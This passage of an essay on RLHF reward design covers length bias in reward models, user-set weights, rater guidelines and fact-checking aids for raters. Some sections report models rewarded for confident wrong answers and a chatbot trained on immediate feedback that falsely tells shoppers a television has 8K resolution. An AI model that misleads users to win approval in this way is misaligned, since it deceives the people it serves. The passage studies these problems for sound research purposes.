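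A developer can't determine w from the two scores. Two developers could accept every number the model produces and still disagree about w. One might choose 0 because the task gives no credit for length, while the other chooses 1 to respect the raters' preference for long answers. More data would improve the scores but wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

*ODIN* justifies giving the length score zero weight by calling the length reward spurious, but this assumes a standard of quality that excludes length. Even a developer who holds that standard should hesitate to discard the whole length score, because it also reflects content that comes with length.

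### Leaving the weight to the user

If the right weight depends on the reader, the developer could keep both scores and let each user set w. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses the general choice between building preferences into an algorithm's training and applying them afterwards to what it has learned.

One of his cases is a model that estimates the probability that an answer is acceptable, so that a system can decide whether to show it. Suppose showing a bad answer counts as a loss of 7 and withholding a good one as a loss of 3. The system should then show an answer only if the probability is at least 7/(7 + 3), or 70%. A model that learns plain probabilities might give half the answers 80% and half 20%, and the system would show the ones given 80%.

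A developer could instead penalise more harmful errors more heavily during training. Gans shows that this can weaken the incentive to learn fine distinctions, so the model's estimates shrink towards the middle, for example to 60% and 40%. No answer would then reach the 70% threshold, so the system would show none. Changing the threshold afterwards might fix this example, but it can't restore distinctions that the model never learned.

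Gans proves that, under certain conditions, learning first and applying preferences later is at least as good as building preferences into training, whatever decision the predictions are used for. The main condition is that building in preferences makes extra information less valuable to the training process. This condition can fail for some ways of weighting errors, so the theorem does not justify separation in every case.

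Suppose RLHF trains a policy with one set of weights on several qualities of an answer, while users' weights vary. When β is low, the policy concentrates on the answer that is best for the training weights. A system that first learned the user's weights and then picked the best available answer would do better on average, as long as some users' weights favour a different answer.

This result applies well to length. Suppose Joan's weight on length is 1 and that of the customer in the shop is −0.5. Joan's reward for the long answer is 0.4 higher than for the short one, and the customer's is 0.5 lower. A policy trained with w = 0 and β = 0.1 gives both of them the short answer 88% of the time. That suits the customer, but Joan gets the answer she prefers only 12% of the time. A system that has both answers could use each person's weight to choose the one that person prefers.

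The system can only pick from the answers it draws. If it draws four from the policy trained with w = 0, there is a 40% chance that at least one is the long answer. If it draws four from the starting policy, which gives the two answers equal probability, the chance is 94%. A developer who plans to let users set the weight should therefore avoid first training the policy hard on the quality score alone, unless the policy can take the user's weight as an input.

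Gans's comparison assumes that choosing among all possible answers takes no computing, but generating four answers takes about four times as much as generating one. He accepts that building preferences into training can be better when a system can generate only a few answers. His paper is theoretical and doesn't test these claims on length.

Users also have limited attention. Gans cites a study in which radiologists who received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system often overrode them with less accurate judgments of their own. In his model, a tool with preferences built in can do more good than a more informative one that people find too demanding to use. Few people asking how to clean a bathroom will stop to choose a value of w. Gans points out that a simple interface can often avoid the trade-off. For length, this could be a sensible default with "shorter" and "longer" buttons.

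The length score includes content that comes with length, so pressing the "shorter" button would lower the reward for useful detail as well as padding. A user who pressed it several times might lose the warning about bleach and ammonia. The buttons would be safer if the scores were trained on pairs with the same content, or if a rule exempted safety warnings. Someone who shares Maya's false belief that length shows care would press "longer" because of it.

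### What each view would do with the length score

On the measurement view, the case for removing the effect of length at equal content is the same as the case for a length penalty. Discarding everything that correlates with length removes more than that, and is safe only where longer answers contain no more of what the task asks for. That may be true of trivia questions with one-word answers, but it isn't true of requests for medical explanations. If the raters are biased, agreement with them is also the wrong test of success on this view, so *ODIN*'s small loss of accuracy is not evidence for or against it. The developer needs to test the method on answers of known quality instead.

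The actual-preference view supports lowering w only until the reward model favours length as much as the raters do. ALBM comes closer to this view than *ODIN* because it sets the weight by predicting what raters choose. If raters only stand in for users, user-set weights come closer still, because each user decides how much length should count in the answers she gets.

On the informed-preference view, w should keep Joan's share of the length effect and drop Maya's. None of these methods can separate the two shares, so a developer would have to fit w to choices that raters made after learning the facts about length. This view also justifies user-set weights if the interface gives users the same facts.

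The role-standard view favours a weight that depends on the request, as in ALBM, but not one learned from whatever raters chose. A good assistant would respect a user's general setting for shorter answers, as long as that didn't mean leaving out something she needed to know.

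## Do new rater guidelines correct preferences or replace them?

*ODIN* and ALBM work with choices that raters have already made. A developer can also rewrite the instructions so that raters choose differently. Suppose new guidelines tell raters to pick the shorter answer whenever both are correct. Maya and Joan now both choose the 150-token answer over the 400-token one because the developer asked them to, and the length effect disappears from their labels. But Maya still thinks length shows care, and Joan still enjoys the background.

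Whether a guideline corrects raters' preferences or replaces them depends on what it asks raters to do. A guideline that asks raters to read both answers to the end and pick the one they would rather have received still leaves the choice to them.

### Four things a guideline can do

Instructions about length can work in four ways, shown here with invented examples.

| What the guideline does | Example | What Joan's label reports |
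|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the question | "Choose the answer you would rather have received." | Her own preference |
| Directs attention | "Read both answers to the end. Note anything missing or repeated." | Her own preference after closer reading |
| Splits the score | "Rate correctness and verbosity separately, from 0 to 4." | Her estimate of each quality |
| Sets a value | "If both answers are correct, choose the shorter." | The developer's preference |

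A simple test is whether a rater who follows the instruction perfectly could still choose the long answer because she likes it. Joan could under the first two instructions but not the last. When the developer splits the score, Joan can report that an answer is very detailed without saying whether that is good or bad, and someone else has to decide how much detail should count.

Clarifying the question matters because raters can interpret it differently without knowing it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply her own meaning consistently, so asking her again won't reveal the problem. A developer has to interview raters about how they read the criteria, or look for groups that respond differently to the same items.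 The developer should rewrite the question if raters disagree about what it means, but might personalise the model if the disagreement is about values.

Telling raters to read carefully can show why they like long answers. In the earlier example based on Xing's model, 62% of each group chose a padded answer, the first group because its length swayed them and the second because they valued the padded answer more. Suppose the instruction doubles how much the value raters see in each answer influences their choice, and leaves the effect of length unchanged. The first group now chooses the short answer 62% of the time, while the second chooses the padded answer 73% of the time. The instruction moves the groups in opposite directions because it doesn't favor either answer.

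An instruction about what to look for can still favour one side. If the developer asks raters to look only for repetition, they will mostly find reasons to reject long answers. Asking them to look for missing information as well gives long answers a fair reading.

### What published guidelines ask of raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a developer can give raters. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can supply independent evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they can have authority to decide how the system behaves, as a representative sample of the population.

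The wording of a question can suggest which role raters should take. A developer who asks "Which best fits company policy?" is asking raters to apply the designers' judgment, while one who asks what most people would find offensive is asking them to report on public opinion. To give raters authority, a developer could ask whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all.

Coyne notes that OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences". They selected raters partly for agreement with their own judgments. He also quotes Anthropic's researchers, who that year let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Those raters' comparisons became the HH data, so the length effect in that data probably reflects the raters' own taste more than a length effect from OpenAI's pipeline would.

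But OpenAI's instructions also asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own understanding of the words. If raters choose differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of all three.

Later datasets addressed length more directly. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The raters first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. *HelpSteer* defines verbosity as the amount of detail in an answer, which doesn't imply that less is better.

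A separate verbosity score doesn't by itself make answers shorter. Wang and colleagues used their ratings to train a model that writes answers to match requested scores. Unless they stated otherwise, they requested the maximum score of 4 for verbosity, helpfulness and correctness. Another developer could train a model on the same ratings and request terse answers.

The guideline in the *ODIN* human study (2024) was less neutral. Its "Efficiency and Brevity" criterion called for "comprehensive yet concise information" and discouraged repetition and excessive detail. Another criterion discouraged unrelated information and tangents. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked raters to focus on the "substance" of answers.

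The four *ODIN* criteria and five *HelpSteer* attributes don't cover expressed confidence, so a confident tone can still raise a rater's score for correctness or clarity. A developer could add a rule that answers should sound only as certain as the evidence allows, but a rater can't apply that rule without knowing how good the evidence is.

### When raters have no settled view

So far, Maya and Joan have each had a preference that the guideline could leave alone or override. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no settled preference, or construct one while answering. They examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which use a 100-point scale, and compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to the same or very similar material. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

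One PRISM rater saw the same reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons between prompts with the same meaning but different wording.

Some of these differences may reflect haste or misreading, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. The results also don't measure preferences about length. Still, a rater who hasn't thought about how much background an answer should include might be as unsettled about it as Joe was about cake and fruit. If so, a guideline that asks for brevity gives her a standard where she had none, rather than correcting or replacing a preference. The developer should take responsibility for choosing that standard.

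Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a genuine preference should stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings, predict actual choices and fit with related attitudes. These tests can identify unstable answers, but they don't establish that a preference is genuine in the sense used here. Maya might always choose long answers, in surveys and in daily life, because of a persistent false belief about them.

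A developer can test whether a guideline's wording influences raters by writing two versions that mean the same thing and assigning them to raters at random. If the effect of response length on the labels differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the wording has influenced the labels, and the developer shouldn't present either group's result as simply what raters prefer.

### Do instructions change raters' choices?

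Randomised experiments on instructions give better evidence than comparisons between datasets. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short paths through a simple delivery game. They taught everyone how the game awarded points, then tried to influence how people used that knowledge to choose between paths.

The researchers mainly compared two ways of judging a path, by the points it has earned so far or by the quality of its decisions. By the second standard, a vehicle heading sensibly for a large reward can beat one that has just collected a coin. In the basic version, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were which path had better immediate outcomes and which reflected better decision-making.

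| Change | People per group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Show each path's score on the chosen standard | 39–43 | Significant shift towards both standards |
| Train people to apply the standard | 10 | Significant shift towards both standards |
| Train them in one game, then test them in another | 10 | Significant shift for points only |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small significant shift for points only |
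| Reword the question in a game with random outcomes | 10 | No significant shift towards the intended standard |

In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the points standard with one based on expected results. They tried to encourage this standard by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?", but the question significantly moved people towards the decision-making standard instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the experiments could easily miss modest effects. Still, they suggest that rewording a question can have small or unexpected effects, while training has a stronger effect. A developer who revises a guideline should therefore record the training and screening tests used with it.

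Making raters follow a standard more closely doesn't always improve the reward function learned from their choices. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to compare total points, their choices fitted that standard better, but the resulting reward functions performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to limits on what can be learned about the rewards from such comparisons.

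They say they aim to change how people express preferences without changing the underlying rewards. In the game, they could check the result against rewards they had set themselves. Nobody has set how much Joan values background information, so if a new instruction changes her choice between two answers, we can't tell from her label whether she is expressing her preference more accurately or following a different one.

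Information about the model can also change raters' choices, even when the instructions don't specify what to value. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, randomly assigned people to watch a simulated car driving well, watch it crashing, or watch no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of legal driving clips, each with a faster and a more cautious option. After attention checks and balancing, the researchers analysed 138 of the 259 people they had recruited, with 46 in each group.

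People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

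The finding may matter for how raters judge expressed confidence, although nobody in the study rated text. A rater who believes a model is usually right might favour a direct answer because she expects its confidence to be justified. Learning that the model often makes confident mistakes could change her choice without changing how much she values directness.

Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation by whether the examples shown to raters represent the system's actual behaviour. By that test, a developer may show raters a representative sample of long answers, but not a selection of the worst ones. Accuracy also helped training in three of their four simulated settings, where the trained system did best when the simulated rater knew how often the system acted at random.

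### Did clearer guidelines reduce the length effect?

Published datasets offer a more direct, but weaker, test of guidelines about length. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in *HelpSteer* and 0.06 in its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024). *HelpSteer2* takes the drop as a sign that verbosity influenced raters less. *HelpSteer2*'s answers also varied less in verbosity, which tends to weaken a correlation, but if nothing else had changed, this would have reduced it only to about 0.21.

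The datasets also differed in their prompts and answers. Prompts in *HelpSteer2* averaged 712 characters, down from 2,492, many belonged to longer conversations, and the answers were more detailed on average. Extra detail may therefore have improved the new answers less, whatever the raters' instructions. To isolate the effect of a guideline, a developer would need two groups of raters to judge the same answers under different instructions.

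*HelpSteer2-Preference* examined the reasons raters gave for their choices. A language model classified these reasons and found stylistic factors in only 5.9% of them, which the paper presents as a sign that telling raters to focus on substance worked. But the classification treated verbosity as a separate attribute, so the 5.9% doesn't measure how often raters mentioned length. Raters who know they should focus on substance may also respond to style without mentioning it in their explanations.

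### When the guideline asks for brevity

The eight students in the *ODIN* study preferred ODIN's policies to those trained with a length penalty. Citing this as evidence that people prefer concise answers would be circular, because the guideline had told the students to value concision. A student who preferred longer answers would have had to set that preference aside to follow it.

Suppose the students' own tastes give a concise answer log odds of −0.5 against a detailed one, so they would choose it 38% of the time. If the guideline adds 0.9, the log odds become 0.4 and they choose it 60% of the time. Students whose own tastes gave log odds of 0.4 and who ignored the guideline would also choose it 60% of the time, so we can't tell the two cases apart from that rate.

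Matching the policies on average length limited how much the brevity criterion could have favoured either method, although individual answers could still differ in length or padding. The study supports the narrower claim that the students judged the *ODIN* answers better by the stated criteria at similar average lengths.

*ODIN* also did better when GPT-4, the automated judge, was told to rate the "level of details" along with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. Its advantage therefore probably doesn't depend entirely on asking for brevity, although GPT-4's verdicts still can't show what length people prefer.

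A developer could test this by randomly giving half the raters the full guideline and the other half a version without the criteria on brevity and tangents. Both groups would compare concise and detailed answers to the same prompts. The second group's choices would be better evidence of what raters like, and the difference between the groups would show how much the criteria changed raters' choices. Eight students would be too few to represent users, however many pairs they judged.

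### Which guidelines each view allows

On the measurement view, a developer may tell raters what to value if the instruction correctly describes the quality the task defines. Such an instruction does not override raters' preferences. Checking raters against reference labels also makes sense on this view, but high agreement shows only that raters have learned the standard, not that the standard is right.

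The actual-preference view allows a developer to clarify the question, and its refined version also allows instructions that prevent careless reading. The view doesn't allow the developer to tell raters to choose the shorter answer, or to remove raters because they disagree with its judgments. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat, because removing those raters suppresses the independent preferences that the ratings were meant to collect.

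A developer who holds the informed-preference view can also tell raters that long answers in the dataset are no more reliable than short ones. Maya may then change her choice, but Joan must remain free to keep hers. If the developer instead instructs both to choose the short answer, their ratings no longer show whose preference the information would have changed, and this view treats that difference as decisive.

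The role-standard view gives the best reason to tell raters what to value, because the guideline can state what a good assistant owes its users. Whoever writes the guideline still needs the standing to set those norms. Coyne describes one approach, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group chooses the principles and a language model applies them. Language models, like human raters, can benefit from detailed instructions. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), adding the original human guidelines improved the models' performance on every dataset tested. If a guideline fully determines the choice, the human rater contributes skill in applying it but no preference of her own.

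A developer can therefore defend a brevity guideline as an openly stated decision about how its model should answer, but can't use the resulting labels as evidence that people prefer short answers. That evidence would have to come from raters who were free to choose the long ones. Coyne warns that presenting designers' decisions as raters' judgments can appear to shift responsibility away from the designers.

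## What does fact-checking help change in raters' judgments?

A brevity guideline tells raters what to value, whereas fact-checking help gives them information about whether an answer's claims are true. Suppose a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. One answer says flatly that it opened in 1932, and the other says it probably opened in 1937, the correct year. A rater who doesn't know the date may pick the first answer because it sounds surer. She wants the true answer but is guessing which one that is from its tone, much as Maya guesses from length.

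A reward model trained on such choices learns to score confident wrong answers above hesitant correct ones. If the rater were shown a reliable page about the bridge, she could correct her choice, and the developer wouldn't have to decide how much credit to give a confident tone or a longer answer.

### Tone and length as signs of accuracy

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran an early test of how tone affects raters. They asked five language models for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They told the models to answer authoritatively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, and gave no such instruction for a fifth set of answers. Raters never saw these instructions. One group scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers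 were. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Errors marked by raters | Errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, raters marked fewer errors while the researchers found more. For cautious answers, the raters' error rate was more than half the researchers' rate, but for authoritative answers it was less than a tenth (2.2% against 24.6%). Each of the researchers' figures comes from at most 60 answers, so the rise in actual errors could be chance, but sampling error can't explain so wide a gap between raters and researchers on authoritative answers.

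The raters' instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But judging by the pay rates, they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, and they had to look for seven kinds of error in each. Telling raters to check facts evidently doesn't ensure that they find the errors.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. The correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since good answers may sound more assertive. The hidden instructions give better evidence, because raters scored the cautious answers lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so it changed more than tone.

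In another experiment, with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. Raters may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not minded much. On the informed-preference view, the scores would be mistaken only if raters missed the errors. We can't tell which happened from the scores alone, but we could find out by giving raters the facts and asking them again.

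Length can mislead people in the same way as tone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The typical long explanation was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one was 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

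People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a participant trusted a right answer more than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones, where chance is 0.50. This is Maya's mistake, although the participants were judging accuracy rather than stating a preference.

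Raters also responded strongly to expressed confidence, which is reasonable if the model sounds sure only when it has good grounds. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

That study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all now old, but more recent work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the finding of excessive trust beyond English. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options to multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options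 were presented as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

Raters can miss errors even when they compare whole answers side by side. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual answers to each prompt, then planted errors in one of them. Three raters working without help called 18% of the pairs ties on average. When they chose, they picked the answer without planted errors 77% of the time, so about 63% of all their judgments were right and 19% were wrong.

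The researchers built a tool that splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for each one. The tool raised the accuracy of a simple GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81%, though a judge with a more elaborate prompt reached 78% without the tool. They gave it only to language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would help people.

### Giving raters an AI fact-checker

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of help on human raters. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority decided whether it counted as accurate. The researchers then recruited ordinary raters through Prolific. With web search but no other help, these raters agreed with the fact-checkers on 75.1% of sentences.

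The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. They used the share of valid runs that agreed on that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

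The AI was least accurate where its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Letting the raters decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest gave overall accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

The researchers tested whether help could improve the raters further, using ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The last group saw a "debate", made up of one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

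On the 280 hard sentences, individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Showing them search results with selected quotes raised this to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, and neither was clearly different from accuracy without help.

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotes. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. But raters decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, so most of that accuracy came from the AI. This round was open to people who had done the task before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the gain.

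### Why quotes helped and verdicts misled

The kinds of help differ much more than overall accuracy suggests. The table splits the hard sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for groups who didn't see that verdict. The last figure isn't in the paper but can be calculated from its other averages.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
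| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The AI's verdicts helped most when they were right, but did serious harm when they were wrong. Raters over-relied on the AI and made errors they would have avoided on their own. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit.

Quotes helped raters when the AI was right and had no detectable effect when it was wrong, probably because a rater given a quote still has to compare the claim with the source, while a rater given a verdict can skip that step. The AI can also draw the wrong conclusion from a sound source, and a rater who sees only the source may then reach the right one.

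Raters over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned them that its output could be misleading and its verdict could be wrong. A bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance. Haste doesn't seem to fully explain it, because every form of help made raters spend longer on each sentence.

Quotes can leave people confident in wrong judgments. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw retrieved evidence had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they judged claims wrongly. They were more confident than people who saw an AI's explanation. Changing the style of explanation may not solve the problem, since *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that it substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

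Verdicts would produce more correct ratings than quotes if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time and the gains and losses in the table stayed the same. But a developer with such an AI has less need for raters to check facts. On the sentences where the AI was most confident, it was more accurate by itself than raters were with any form of help.

### When practice replaced the help

In a later round, quotes no longer produced a significant improvement. By then, many people in the pool had practised on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all 1,918 sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the hard ones. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%.

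Jain and colleagues attribute the change to the raters' greater skill. All the raters could search the web, so the quotes mainly saved them the work of finding good sources. A practised rater can probably find good sources without help, so the quotes add little, but a wrong verdict can still mislead her. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to practise, and those who came back may have been better at the task from the start.

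The combined system was right 90.3% of the time with majority votes from unassisted raters and 90.5% with votes from raters given quotes. A developer whose raters already check facts well might therefore gain almost nothing from adding quotes. But these raters had only one sentence to check. A rater comparing two 400-word answers may not check any claims at all, however skilled she is, so quotes could still help her. The researchers have since revised their paper, but the sentences the raters checked and the AI still date from 2023 and 2024. People would probably outperform a current fact-checking model on fewer sentences.

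### Does the choice stay with the rater?

Fact-checking help seems to interfere less with raters' preferences than a length penalty or a brevity guideline. A quote from a reliable source only helps Joan check whether a claim is true. She can still choose an inaccurate answer if she prefers it, so any change in her choice should reflect her own values and better information. This is how Harsanyi describes an informed preference.

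Over-reliance undermines that argument when the help includes verdicts. On sentences where the AI was wrong, about 16 more ratings in every 100 were wrong with quotes, reasoning and verdicts than with no help. When comparing two answers, raters misled in this way would give labels that reflect the AI's mistakes as well as their own values. If the developer built the fact-checker and the policy from the same model, the two might make the same mistakes, and raters could reward errors they would otherwise have caught.

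Suggestions can also influence judgments that have no single correct answer. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), people labelled the topics of documents. Their chance-adjusted agreement with a language model's labels averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. The suggestions may have been good, but people were less likely to choose the same topics without them. A tool that recommended one of two answers might shift raters' preferences in the same way, so fact-checking help should assess only the claims in the answers, without recommending one.

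Even accurate quotes might change how much a rater cares about accuracy, as well as what she believes. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters who checked an answer for errors before scoring it gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. Some of that difference is expected, because a person's scores should match her own list of errors better than someone else's. But if checking a trivial date makes Joan reject an answer she would still prefer on reflection, the help has also changed how she weighs accuracy against other qualities. A developer can test for this by showing some raters quotes that only confirm claims both answers share. Such quotes draw attention to accuracy without favouring either answer.

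The views differ on whether over-reliance matters in itself. On the measurement view, when the quality being measured is accuracy, all that matters is which method gives the most accurate labels. A developer could show raters verdicts when this raises accuracy, or let the AI decide without a rater, as the combined system did for 1,638 sentences. The role-standard view permits the same for the norm of truthfulness.

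The informed-preference view is stricter because the label has to reflect what the rater herself would choose. It supports showing her quotes, but it supports showing her verdicts only if they leave her better informed. The actual-preference view gives the least support for fact-checking. If raters stand in for users who will never check an answer, the raters' choices after checking may be a worse guide to what those users choose. A developer could reply that a false belief impairs a choice, but that reply is close to the informed-preference view.

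### Rate, check, rate again

Fact-checking help can also show how much of a preference comes from false beliefs. In a two-stage design, a rater first compares two answers and records her choice. The developer then shows her quotes about the claims in both answers, without saying whether the claims are true, and asks her to choose again. If the quotes change her choice, her first choice depended on a factual error, while a preference that remains may be genuine.

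Recording the first choice before showing the quotes lets the developer compare it with the second. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling text in several languages, also collected people's judgments before showing them a model's labels, but did so to keep the labels from influencing those judgments.

A control group also has to choose twice, but without seeing quotes. Raters can change their minds just because they have had a second look, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often gave different scores to the same material. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

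| Pair | Choice counted | First choice | Second look only | After seeing quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer with an error, hedged correct answer | Confident | 60% | 55% | 25% |
| Long answer, short answer, both accurate | Long | 62% | 60% | 56% |

For the first pair, the share choosing the confident but false answer falls by 35 points. A second look accounts for 5 of these points, which may reflect haste in the first choices, and the quotes account for the other 30. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the false answer's reward is 0.41 higher than the correct answer's when fitted to the first choices, and 1.10 lower when fitted to the choices made after seeing the quotes. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy would favour the false answer by about 58 to 1 if trained on the first choices, and the correct answer by about 59,000 to 1 if trained on the later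 ones.

For the second pair, the quotes reveal no errors, but they show that the short answer is just as accurate, which gives Maya a reason to reconsider. The share choosing the long answer falls 6 points, from 62% to 56%, and the quotes account for 4 of those points. The length effect shrinks from 0.49 to 0.24 in log odds, so about half of it remains, and Joan's choices would be part of that half.

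Some of the 25% of raters who still choose the confident false answer may not have realised that it is false, so their choice doesn't prove a genuine preference for it. Even with quotes, the Google DeepMind raters were wrong about 27% of the hard sentences. The developer should therefore ask each rater which claims she now believes. If 15 of those 25 in every 100 raters still accept the false claim, only the other 10 have knowingly chosen the false answer.

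Some raters may also stick to their first choice because they don't want to seem inconsistent. To test this, a third group could see the quotes before choosing. If fewer of them choose the confident false answer than in the group that chose twice, making a first choice kept some raters from switching. A learned habit, such as favouring long essays, could also persist however many facts raters see.

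Programming is a useful comparison because raters can run the code. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), people tried two programs before voting for the better one. Two experienced programmers later rejudged 470 of these comparisons and agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. Many of the disagreements involved programs that both worked but differed in how they handled input, error messages or interaction with the user, so they could reflect genuine preferences. The study didn't record how people would have voted before running the code, so it doesn't show whether running it changed their votes.

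A two-stage test needs many comparisons if the expected change is small. A developer would need about 1,400 comparisons in each of two separate groups to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 62% to 56% in the share choosing the long answer, at the 5% significance level. If the same raters choose twice, with 8% switching to the short answer and 2% to the long one, about 290 comparisons would be enough, not counting the control group. Checking correctness doesn't make close preferences easier to measure. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed the votes from *BigCodeArena* and found that 41% of model pairs were close enough to need more than 300 judgments each.

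### Has anyone measured the change?

The fact-checking experiments mostly measured whether raters judged facts correctly, not which answer they preferred overall. A rater could get much better at spotting false dates and still choose the same answers. No published study appears to have asked raters to choose between two ordinary chatbot answers, shown them evidence about the claims and asked them to choose again, while a control group chose again without the evidence.

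The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Participants shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about the options. They decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction with the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

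| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 |

Participants first rated the chatbots almost the same. After learning the outcomes, they rated the one trained on immediate feedback more than a point lower. They had been satisfied partly because they believed what it told them. In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot trained this way falsely claims that televisions have 8K resolution.

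This shows that facts can change an overall judgment, not only a judgment of accuracy. But learning that you have bought the wrong television is more vivid than reading a quote about a date, and the participants rated one chatbot instead of choosing between two answers. The study also had no randomly assigned group that rated twice without learning the outcome. The result is therefore weak evidence about how large the change would be for ordinary answers, and no evidence about length.

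Choices that raters make after learning the facts could be useful for training. Liang and colleagues trained one of their chatbots on comparisons by a language model that stood in for customers and saw a simulated outcome before choosing. A developer could similarly train a reward model on the choices raters make after seeing the facts, and use their earlier choices only to measure how much the facts changed their judgments.

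### Between equally accurate answers

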